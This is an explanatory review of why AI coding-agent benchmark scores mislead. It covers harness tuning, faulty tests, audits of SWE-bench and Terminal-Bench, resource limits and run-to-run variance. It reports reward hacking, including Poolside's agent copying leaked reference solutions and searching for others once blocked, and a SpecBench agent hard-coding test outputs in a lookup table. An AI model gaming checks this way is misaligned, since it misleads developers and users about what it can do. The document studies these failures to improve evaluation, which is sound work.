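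With this in mind, Xia and colleagues built a harness that reminds the agent at certain moments to compare its work with the task's requirements, rather than telling it how to fix a particular problem. This harness gained 3.2 points on DeepSWE, and another version gained 5.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with no tuning on either benchmark. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result is convincing alone. But scores rose in all twelve combinations of model, harness and benchmark that the researchers tried, which would be surprising if the method did nothing, even allowing for the tasks that many of the combinations share.

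Two further results suggest that other tuned harnesses do badly on new tasks because advice drawn from a few examples is often too specific to help on others. When the researchers replaced the reminders with specific corrections, the DeepSWE score dropped from 76.4% to 65.5%. Harnesses built from only 25 or 50 tasks also did worse than the untuned one, while those built from 75 or 100 did better.

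### How much of a tuning gain is real

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to divide such gains into their causes. They searched the tuned harnesses for shortcuts that exploit quirks of the benchmark, disabled them, and measured how much of the gain disappeared. They also gave the original harness as much computing as the tuned one used, to measure the effect of extra attempts alone. Across 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts explained 54% of it on average and extra computing 14%. The rest is an upper limit on real improvement, because some shortcuts are hard to find or remove.

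Much of the 54% comes from two benchmarks with unusually strong quirks, neither of which involves coding. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, one harness became a 503-line program that solved every tuning task without calling the language model. LiveMath consists of multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics. In 21 of its 35 tuning questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was always the right answer. All three tuning methods in the study found this pattern.

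LiveMath's held-out questions have the same quirk. One small model with a tuned harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the special option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall held-out score would have looked like progress in mathematics. A held-out set therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test, since the same trick may work on it.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the researchers found shortcuts in only one of the five cases with a significant gain, where they explained 23% of the gain. But in two of the other four, the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. A harness can therefore overfit its tuning tasks without containing any trick that a reader of the code would recognise. This weakens an argument in *Meta-Harness* that overfitting is easier to inspect in a harness than in a model. The argument holds for a hard-coded list of answers,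 but less well for advice that happens to suit the tuning tasks.

A common safeguard is to choose the final harness by its score on a separate validation set. *MemoHarness* (2026) does this, so it doesn't always select the version that scored highest during the search. It describes the benefit on unfamiliar benchmarks as "positive but selective", with the best results when the tuning tasks were long and needed many tools. When Ding and colleagues added a validation set to one of their methods, the held-out score rose in 10 of 16 cases and fell in 6. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose by 8.5 points on average. A validation set is worth having, but the final measurement still needs tasks that nobody has used for tuning or selection.

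### Training on similar tasks

A company that trains its own models can also train them on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Pi and colleagues had a language model write large numbers of terminal tasks, with input files and tests. Many of the tasks combined three to five basic skills from areas such as debugging, security and data processing. They then trained models on attempts at these tasks, along with mathematics and programming problems converted to the same format. The score of a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%, higher than the 23.9% scored by a 480-billion-parameter model.

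This kind of training is legitimate, since debugging and data processing are useful skills that models acquire through practice. But the generated tasks copy Terminal-Bench's file layout, and the converted problems use the instructions from Terminus 2, the harness the researchers then used to run the benchmark. A model that starts at 3% may fail many tasks because it can't keep to the reply format that Terminus 2 requires. Learning the format would raise its score a lot without making it a better engineer in another harness. Testing the trained model in a harness with a different format would help separate gains in engineering skill from gains due to learning the format.

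The pressure is greater in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Adams, Patankar and Martin describe in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how Poolside, a company that builds coding models, got a clear warning of what can go wrong. Over one weekend, the score of its Laguna M.1 model on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, and an employee wrote in the company chat that "we need reward hacking police". The company doesn't specify whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. The new score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones.

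The team was suspicious because the model hadn't improved on other benchmarks. The agent had been finding the reference solutions, which the benchmark's makers had accidentally left where an agent could reach them. A copied solution passes the tests, so training rewards copying as much as solving the task. After the team blocked access to those solutions, the agent looked for solutions elsewhere. Adams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' agents.

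Rerunning the model would have produced roughly the same 64%, because the jump wasn't luck. Comparing the score with results on other benchmarks exposed the copying, but only because solutions to those were harder to find. If the copying had added only three points over several weeks, the team might well have mistaken the gain for ordinary progress.

### Searching for a better result during a trial

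Optimisation can also happen within a single trial. An agent that can run tests will write code, see which tests fail, make changes and try again. Terminal-Bench hides its tests from the agent, but in everyday programming the agent can usually see and run the project's tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how optimising the visible score affects the finished program. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete piece of software from a written specification. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a data-format parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The agent can run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature, as often as its budget allows. A held-out set tests the features in combination, as a real user would use them. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can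 join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query.

The main measure is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, so a program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 points. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their held-out scores differed widely. Weaker models had larger gaps, though even the strongest had some gap.

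The gap also tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length (28 in the paper's abstract). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

This trend is a weak fit, however, with code size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact awkwardly, and some long ones divide neatly into separate parts. The longest group also has only eight tasks, and one of them, a database, has 11 held-out tests, so each test counts for about nine points. It is reasonable to expect more trouble in larger programs, but the 27-point figure is not a reliable way to predict the gap for a particular project.

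More searching didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. On the C compiler task, one run using Codex produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, the agent wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned its stored output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search software kept the table because its visible score was higher, and discarded the only version that could compile new programs.

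### Does the gap show gaming or limited skill?

The lookup table is plainly a hack, but Zhao and colleagues counted few deliberate exploits, so they go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. More often, an agent had written each feature separately and failed to make the features work together, as an inexperienced programmer might even when trying hard. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't read columns that its joining code had produced.

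The researchers tried showing the agent tests that combine features, so that it would have to make the combinations work. This should have helped a lot if gaming were the main cause of the gap, but the results were mixed. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, so in that case the agent had the skill and lacked a reason to use it. The C compiler gap grew by 25 points, and the gap hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that some combinations are simply hard to program. Weaker models also have larger gaps, which fits an explanation based on skill.

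A program that fails every test in both the visible and held-out sets has a gap of zero between its two scores, so the gap means little without the held-out score beside it.

An earlier study by the same team, included in the paper as an appendix, has a similar problem. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The study counted a result as reward hacking if the program ran faster by itself but the full AI training job that used it didn't. By that definition, 73.8% of the results were hacks, but some of these could have been honest improvements. If a program takes up 2% of a job's running time, doubling its speed shortens the job by only 1%, which may be too little to notice.

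A useful control for SpecBench would be to give some agents the specification but neither set of tests. These agents couldn't game the tests, so any gap between their visible and held-out scores would come from the held-out tests being harder or covering more. One case in the paper is close to this, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points without any optimisation against the visible tests. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted invalid programs, because the test suite used to develop it contained only valid ones.

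For agents that did optimise against the visible tests, the median gap on this task was 55 points. Some of the difference may be due to the optimisation, but the 186,000-line compiler also took much more effort to build. A program that passes the visible tests and fails in use is a problem for prospective users whatever the cause, but anyone trying to fix the agent needs to know the cause. Better tests can discourage gaming, but they can't give the model a skill it lacks.

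## Faulty tasks and tests

In the SpecBench experiment, the lookup table beat the real compiler because the visible tests checked too little. Published benchmarks have the same weakness, and many also have tests that reject working solutions. Either fault can change a score even when nobody has tried to optimise it.

### How the faults arise

In the SWE-bench family, the tests come from the developers' own fix and often check details that only those developers knew. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to show type information in diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another example, the developers of SymPy,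 a mathematics library, fixed three problems in one change. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so an agent can do exactly what it was asked and still fail.

A task's instructions sometimes contradict its tests. In the Terminal-Bench task query-optimize, an agent has to write a faster database query. According to Terminal-Bench, the instructions specified PostgreSQL, but the tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect. Buchanan and colleagues report that the verifier also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a rule missing from the instructions. An agent could have written a good query and still failed because it had added an index to the database while experimenting. The repaired instructions use PostgreSQL throughout and include the rule about the file. The average pass rate then fell from 50% to 43%. The drop may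 be due to chance, but it shows that a repair doesn't always raise scores.

A task can also break after release without anyone editing it. Terminal-Bench supplies ready-made containers, but some tasks depend on packages or web pages that change. This usually makes good solutions fail, but it can also let bad ones pass. In the task overfull-hbox, a broken build left the verifier without a correct answer for comparison, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

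The most common source of false passes is a test that covers too little. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites, in which the code has to pass a password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches (sets of code changes) passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number. In Terminal-Bench's fix-git task, the agent has to recover lost changes and merge them into a project. The tests checked only the contents of the finished files, and the agent could read a folder that contained those files, so it could have passed by copying them. The Terminal-Bench team has since repaired fix-git, but did not repair another task, regex-log, in the same update. The reference solution for regex-log accepts some internet addresses that the instructions rule out, and no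 test covers those addresses.

### What the errors do to a score

Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, the share of its trials that end in a correct solution. Let *a* be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and *b* the false-failure rate, the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Then

observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

The first term counts correct solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong ones that pass. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the scores look like this:

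| True success rate | Correct solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 54% | 8% | 62% |
| 80% | 72% | 4% | 76% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

A true rise from 60% to 80% shows up as a rise from 62% to 76%, because each percentage point of real improvement adds only 1 − *a* − *b*, or 0.7 points, to the score. The errors cancel at a true rate of two-thirds, so the score is too high for agents below that rate and too low for those above it. An agent that never made a mistake would score only 90%, and its developers might spend months looking for a fault in the agent.

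Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction *a* of wrong solutions and rejects a fraction *b* of correct ones. If these rates are the same for all agents and add up to less than one, the better agent always has the higher expected score. But the rates can differ between agents. Suppose agent C succeeds 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong solutions, while agent D succeeds 60% of the time but makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier accepts 40% of its wrong solutions. If the verifier rejects 10% of each agent's correct solutions, C's expected score is 66% and D's is 70%. Training an agent to satisfy tests could plausibly create this kind of difference.

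### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release. Within months, there were more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues then audited all 89 tasks, using three AI agents for most of the search. One agent collected each task's files, past trajectories and user complaints. Another decided whether the task was faulty and suggested a repair. The third challenged that verdict and reran the reference solution, a good way to detect tasks broken by outside changes. The benchmark's maintainers made the final decisions. Their review was needed because only 57% of the tasks the agents flagged ended up on the repair list, and the agents missed 29% of the tasks on it.

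The audit found faults in 28 tasks, 31% of the benchmark. In 16 of them the instructions and tests disagreed, in 12 something outside the benchmark had changed, and in eight the container or its limits got in the way. Some tasks had more than one fault. (The release announcement counts nine tasks with outside changes, not 12.)

Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates among the repaired tasks. In one of these, the agent has to write a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program. Its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the team corrected the tests, which had often rejected valid solutions.

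Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most overall, 12.1 points, while the two weakest of the 19 agents scored lower than before. The formula may explain the difference. False failures lower an agent's score by *p* × *b*, which is small when *p* is small, but false passes raise it by (1 − *p*) × *a*, which is then large. A weak agent therefore gains little when the team loosens an unfair test and can lose a lot when the team tightens a lax one.

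Agents ranked in nearly the same order on versions 2.0 and 2.1. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means the rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated. No agent moved more than three places. An agent with a large lead over another on 2.0, such as 25 points, was almost certainly still ahead on 2.1.

A stable ranking across the two versions isn't evidence that the scores were accurate, since errors that affect all agents alike leave the order unchanged. It doesn't help a company that requires a score of 70% before it will use an agent, because a 12-point shift can move an agent across that threshold. It also doesn't show which of two agents is better when their scores are two points apart. Some stability was to be expected, because 61 of the 89 tasks were the same in both versions and the 19 agents ranged from weak to strong. And if both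 versions leave out the same quality, such as maintainability, their rankings can agree even though neither measures it.

Buchanan also led the 2.1 release, so a check by outsiders is useful. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* compared its AI auditor's findings with the maintainers' list of repairs, which the auditor hadn't seen. The auditor found 14 of 21 separate faults. It also reported serious faults in tasks that weren't on the list, and the researchers confirmed about eight of the 11 they checked by hand. There are therefore probably more faulty tasks than the 28 that were repaired.

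### OpenAI's two audits

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gave the first major estimate of faults in SWE-bench Verified, a reassuringly low 5% to 10% of tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and extended that rate to the other tasks that few or no submissions solved.

OpenAI published a less favourable result on 23 February 2026. It had selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, as in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked for things that weren't in the task description, as in the SymPy example. Another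 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, or about 82 tasks. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to have problems. The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task and the developers' fix, and could change its approach between turns. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report the share of tasks where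 this happened, so the test shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores.

The two problems make each other worse, because when a test requires a name that the task never mentions, an agent that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that works from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. The unfair tasks were partly testing memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's estimate, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

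OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, about five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

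The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, even though 30% were broken. This was possible partly because many broken tasks reject only some correct solutions, and an agent may happen to choose one that passes. Other broken tasks accept incomplete work. Some agents had also found the reference solutions, as Poolside's did.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) provides an independent estimate of how many tasks have tests that are too strict. Aggarwal and Hu gave two AI judges from different companies each task's description and tests, and counted a task as too strict only if both judges agreed. On tasks with known answers, the judges caught 89% of those that were too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. On the full benchmarks, they flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro.

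They then tested the verdicts by running code. They had an AI model loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Of these, 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The correction to the scores, up to 12 points for a leading submission, is therefore an upper limit.

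### Why audits find more false failures than false passes

OpenAI's first audit and Brand and Denain's review both started with tasks that a model kept failing. This is a sensible way to find false failures, but it is likely to miss tasks with weak tests because models tend to pass them. OpenAI's second audit looked for both kinds of fault, but its AI-assisted review named weak tests as the main problem less often than the engineers did (4.1% of the benchmark's tasks versus 9.4%).

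False passes are no harder to prove than false failures. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a single wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test. When a patch fails, either the patch or the test may be wrong, and someone has to compare the patch with a loosely worded description to decide. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) therefore requires a concrete example for either verdict. Its auditors can call a test too strict only if they write a reasonable fix that the test rejects, and too weak only if they show that an actual passing patch is wrong.

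Yu and colleagues used a language model to help write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents, all patches that had passed the original tests. Some of the new tests ran code that the original ones had skipped, and others targeted deliberately faulty patches that the original ones had accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, about one in five, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

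New tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them the new tests required details of the original fix, so they corrected those tests. With those 53 tasks excluded, about 15% of the patches still fail the stronger tests.

The one-in-five figure is a share of passes, whereas *a* in the formula is a share of wrong solutions. For the top agent, the new tests turned 16.6 points of passes into failures, out of 37.8 points of failures in total. If the new tests are always right, *a* is 16.6 ÷ 37.8, or about 0.44, more than twice the value in the worked example. Some of the original failures were probably correct solutions, which would make the true value higher.

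Unlike the Terminal-Bench repairs, the stronger tests also upset the ranking. All 30 agents changed places, the leader fell to fifth, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82. The top five had been within 2.4 points of one another, the kind of close contest that companies advertise, so small differences in how many of their passes were false could easily reorder them.

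The two studies suggest that large errors in opposite directions partly cancel on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower the average leading score by about 15 points, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise a typical leading score by up to nine. The net effect is uncertain because the studies may not have used exactly the same 30 submissions, and some patches that pass the looser tests might fail the stronger ones. But an audit that corrected only the false failures would raise scores and could make them less accurate.

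### Repairing tasks and numbering versions

When an instruction and its test disagree, maintainers can change either one. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, they more often changed the test so that it would accept any correct solution. Z.ai, which had published its own repaired copy of version 2.0, usually changed the instruction to state what the test checked. Buchanan and colleagues object that this tells the agent part of the answer. However, a looser test may also accept wrong solutions.

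*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) kept the tests and edited the instructions. The researchers, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, had 23 engineers review the tasks that earlier checks had flagged. One engineer corrected an instruction, and a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, tried to solve the task from the new text. The team used the new instruction only if that attempt passed. In one task, the agent had to list installed Mac applications. The test expected the name "Sample", but the instruction led agents to write "Sample.app". No agent had solved this task before, but all five systems tested solved it once the instruction stated the naming rule.

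The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that run the tests and collect the results. Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

That score may still include false passes. The engineers discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests, but they wrote no new tests apart from one added check. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by about 16 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody can tell how much of that weakness remains in the new version without applying a similar method to it.

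Fixing tasks or tests makes old and new scores hard to compare, so Terminal-Bench's version numbers show whether a change requires new trials, only regrading, or neither. A change requires new trials if it could have affected what the agent did, as a rewritten instruction could. If only the verifier is corrected, the agent's stored output is still valid and can be regraded without new runs. Under this rule, the move from 2.0 to 2.1 would now count as a new major version because it changed instructions and containers as well as tests.

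Maintainers also remove tasks, as Terminal-Bench did when it dropped eight for version 4.0. Two had publicly available solutions, two led models to refuse the work, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The other two were saturated, meaning that the latest models always solved them. A saturated task can't separate the current models, but removing it lowers their scores. An agent that solved 25 of 74 tasks would drop from 33.8% to 31.9% if the team removed two that it always solved. Its score would fall even though the agent was no worse, which is another reason not to draw a trend line across versions.

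A continuous process still depends on which faults people report. Developers have good reason to report a task that unfairly fails their agent, but little reason to look for one that unfairly passes it, so maintainers need to search for false passes themselves. One way is to deliberately damage a correct solution and check whether it still passes the tests. *Veritas* (2026) tried this on several recent benchmarks. In DeepSWE, 36 of the 106 audited tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of its changes removed. The problem was less common in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where six of the 66 tasks accepted an output that the auditors had corrupted and confirmed to be defective.

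## Hardware, time limits, harnesses and chance

Even when a task and its tests are sound, the same model can get quite different scores. The container may run out of memory, a slow harness may hit the time limit, or the agent may have a lucky run. The resulting differences in score are often as large as the gaps between competing models.

### Memory and processors

Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because containers crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how the company's computers enforced each task's memory limit.

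Container software has two memory settings, the amount it reserves for a container and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the figure in the task's specification, so a trial ended if the agent briefly needed even slightly more, for example while installing a package. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerates brief spikes in memory use.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification (1x) to no cap, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

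| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points but the score barely rose, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. Agents were also succeeding with methods that need a lot of memory, such as using large packages and running heavy test suites.

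The task bn-fit-modify, in which the agent fits a Bayesian network (a model of how variables depend on one another), shows how this happens. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation exhausts the container's memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in tools and stay within the limit. With generous memory, both approaches can work.

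A tight resource limit rewards frugal agents, and a loose one helps agents that use heavy tools. Anthropic considers both worth testing. But most engineers with an ordinary laptop would install such tools, so a tight limit can penalise normal practice.

The 3x threshold is approximate, because a two-point rise in this experiment could be either real or noise. Anthropic saw the same trend in several of its own models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously. It also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need less memory.

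Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below three points unless both agents ran under the same documented conditions. That is a sensible minimum, but even a six-point lead might come from the hardware if one company enforced limits strictly and another had none. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but it didn't measure this.

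### Time limits

Many trials fail because the agent runs out of time. Willison (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0: Analysis*, examined 10,947 trials from 27 leaderboard submissions and found that about 15% of the trials hit the time limit. In the task make-doom-for-mips, which involves building the game Doom for an unusual type of processor, 109 of 123 trials timed out and none passed. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts accounted for more than half of failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The share was 68% for agents using Claude Code and 18% for those using Gemini CLI.

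An agent that times out can still pass, because the benchmark grades whatever work the agent has left behind. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, 11.8% of timed-out trials passed. Those that failed might also have failed with more time. To measure the effect of time directly, Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the normal limit. Small models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved many more tasks but levelled off well below the strongest models, so both time and ability had limited their scores.

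Fair limits are hard to set. In version 2.0, contributors based them on the resources they used themselves, and some were too tight. For the tasks it repaired in version 2.1, the team aimed to give the reference solution and the tests at least 1.5 times what they needed. This ensures that the task is feasible, but the reference solution is a finished script. An agent also needs time to read the instructions, explore the files and recover from mistakes, so the script's running time is a poor guide to how long an agent needs.

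The problem persisted in version 3.0. Justin Bauer, a Snorkel AI researcher who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, reports that some tasks were failing because their resource limits were too low for the work. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method, and Gian Segato, who had written Anthropic's article, ran the experiments. The team ran the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then looked for limits high enough not to affect the scores. It settled on the eight-hour limit and raised the processor and memory limits.

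Leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Most remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds the output limit. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 is an exception. It sometimes hit the time and output limits in its leaderboard run, in which it processed 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The team hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, which may partly account for Sonnet 5's score of 12.4%.

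When limits are generous, the pass rate no longer penalises waste. On Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 58.2% and Fable 5.1 scores 57.9%, but their full runs cost about $600 and $6,200 respectively. Terminal-Bench (2026) removed the limits altogether in a separate project, Terminal-Bench Challenges. During testing, agents would run a full set of tests lasting well over 20 minutes when a few targeted ones would have been enough, which would add to the cost of a real project.

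### What the harness adds

On the version 2.1 leaderboard from Terminal-Bench, six models have scores both in their own company's harness and in Terminus 2.

| Model | Company's own harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
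| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

These differences are large enough to change how models rank. GPT-5.5 is just ahead of Fable 5 when each runs in its own company's harness, but behind it in Terminus 2. Google's newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beats Gemini 3 Pro by 4.4 points in Gemini CLI but loses to it by 4.1 points in Terminus 2.

Harnesses from other companies can raise scores more. In Willison's data, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65.5% in Terminus 2 and 77.3% in Droid, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 63.5% in Terminus 2 to 74.9% in Terminus-KIRA.

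In Buchanan and colleagues' experiments, switching from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by about 30 points, the largest gap they found, and GPT-5.4's by about 20. When the researchers extended the time limit to 32 times the original, GPT-5.4's gap closed and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank to about five points. Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed, since the models could solve many of the same tasks in Terminus 2 when they had more time.

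Whether such a gain is an artefact depends on what the score is for. A 20-point difference due to harness speed is a distortion for a researcher comparing two models. It may be a real benefit for a customer who uses Codex, because a job finished in ten minutes is more useful than the same job finished in an hour. The benefit shrinks if the customer leaves agents to work overnight. A harness that checks its work before stopping may help on any project, but if a company has tuned its harness to a benchmark's five-minute limit, the tuning may help only on that benchmark.

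Sometimes a harness scores badly for a trivial reason. The original containers for Terminal-Bench 2.0 lacked procps, a small package of system utilities, and Claude Code crashed without it. Z.ai fixed this and other container faults in its copy of the benchmark, and reported that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. The rise doesn't reflect the quality of the model or the harness in normal use, where procps is usually present.

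A harness can also score far above others that use the same model by breaking the rules. Terminal-Bench has removed entries by two harnesses, OB-1 and Pilot, for cheating, and changed the scores of some trials by a third, ForgeCode, to zero. Comparisons based on old copies of the leaderboard may still include these results and overstate how much a good harness can help.

Vals AI, a testing company, gave every model the same harness, Terminus 2, in its version of the benchmark. This stops companies from gaining through their own harnesses, but it favours models that suit Terminus 2, such as Gemini 3 Pro. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that performance is a property of the model and harness together. If they are right, no harness is neutral, and a fair comparison of models needs results from several.

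### The same agent, run again

Scores also vary between runs of the same set-up, so a single run can mislead. In February 2026, Terminus 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61 of the 89 tasks in one run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 68.5%. In four more runs started about an hour and a half later, it passed about 62% of trials, nearly seven points lower.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary from run to run. They combined three models, two harnesses and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points.

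A language model produces text one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each choice. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. But small rounding differences remain, partly because the hardware processes requests in varying groups. The scores varied about as much at zero as at the normal settings. Setting the temperature to zero also lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in the researchers' own harness.

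Small differences grow because each token influences the ones after it. In one task, an agent had to add a method to the Django class that splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched the whole folder, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

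The models in this study were weaker than today's best, and the strongest combination solved about 64% of the tasks. Stronger models may vary less between runs on the same tasks, but developers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones that even the best models often fail. Small differences between runs also have more time to grow on longer tasks.

An agent can get nearly the same score on repeated runs while solving a different set of tasks each time. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early study of coding agents, six runs with GPT-4 on a subset of SWE-bench scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once across those runs.

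### How uncertain is a score from 66 tasks?

Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its top three scores in late November 2026 were 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra. With 198 trials per model, these scores correspond to 133, 129 and 127 passes, so first and third place differ by six passes.

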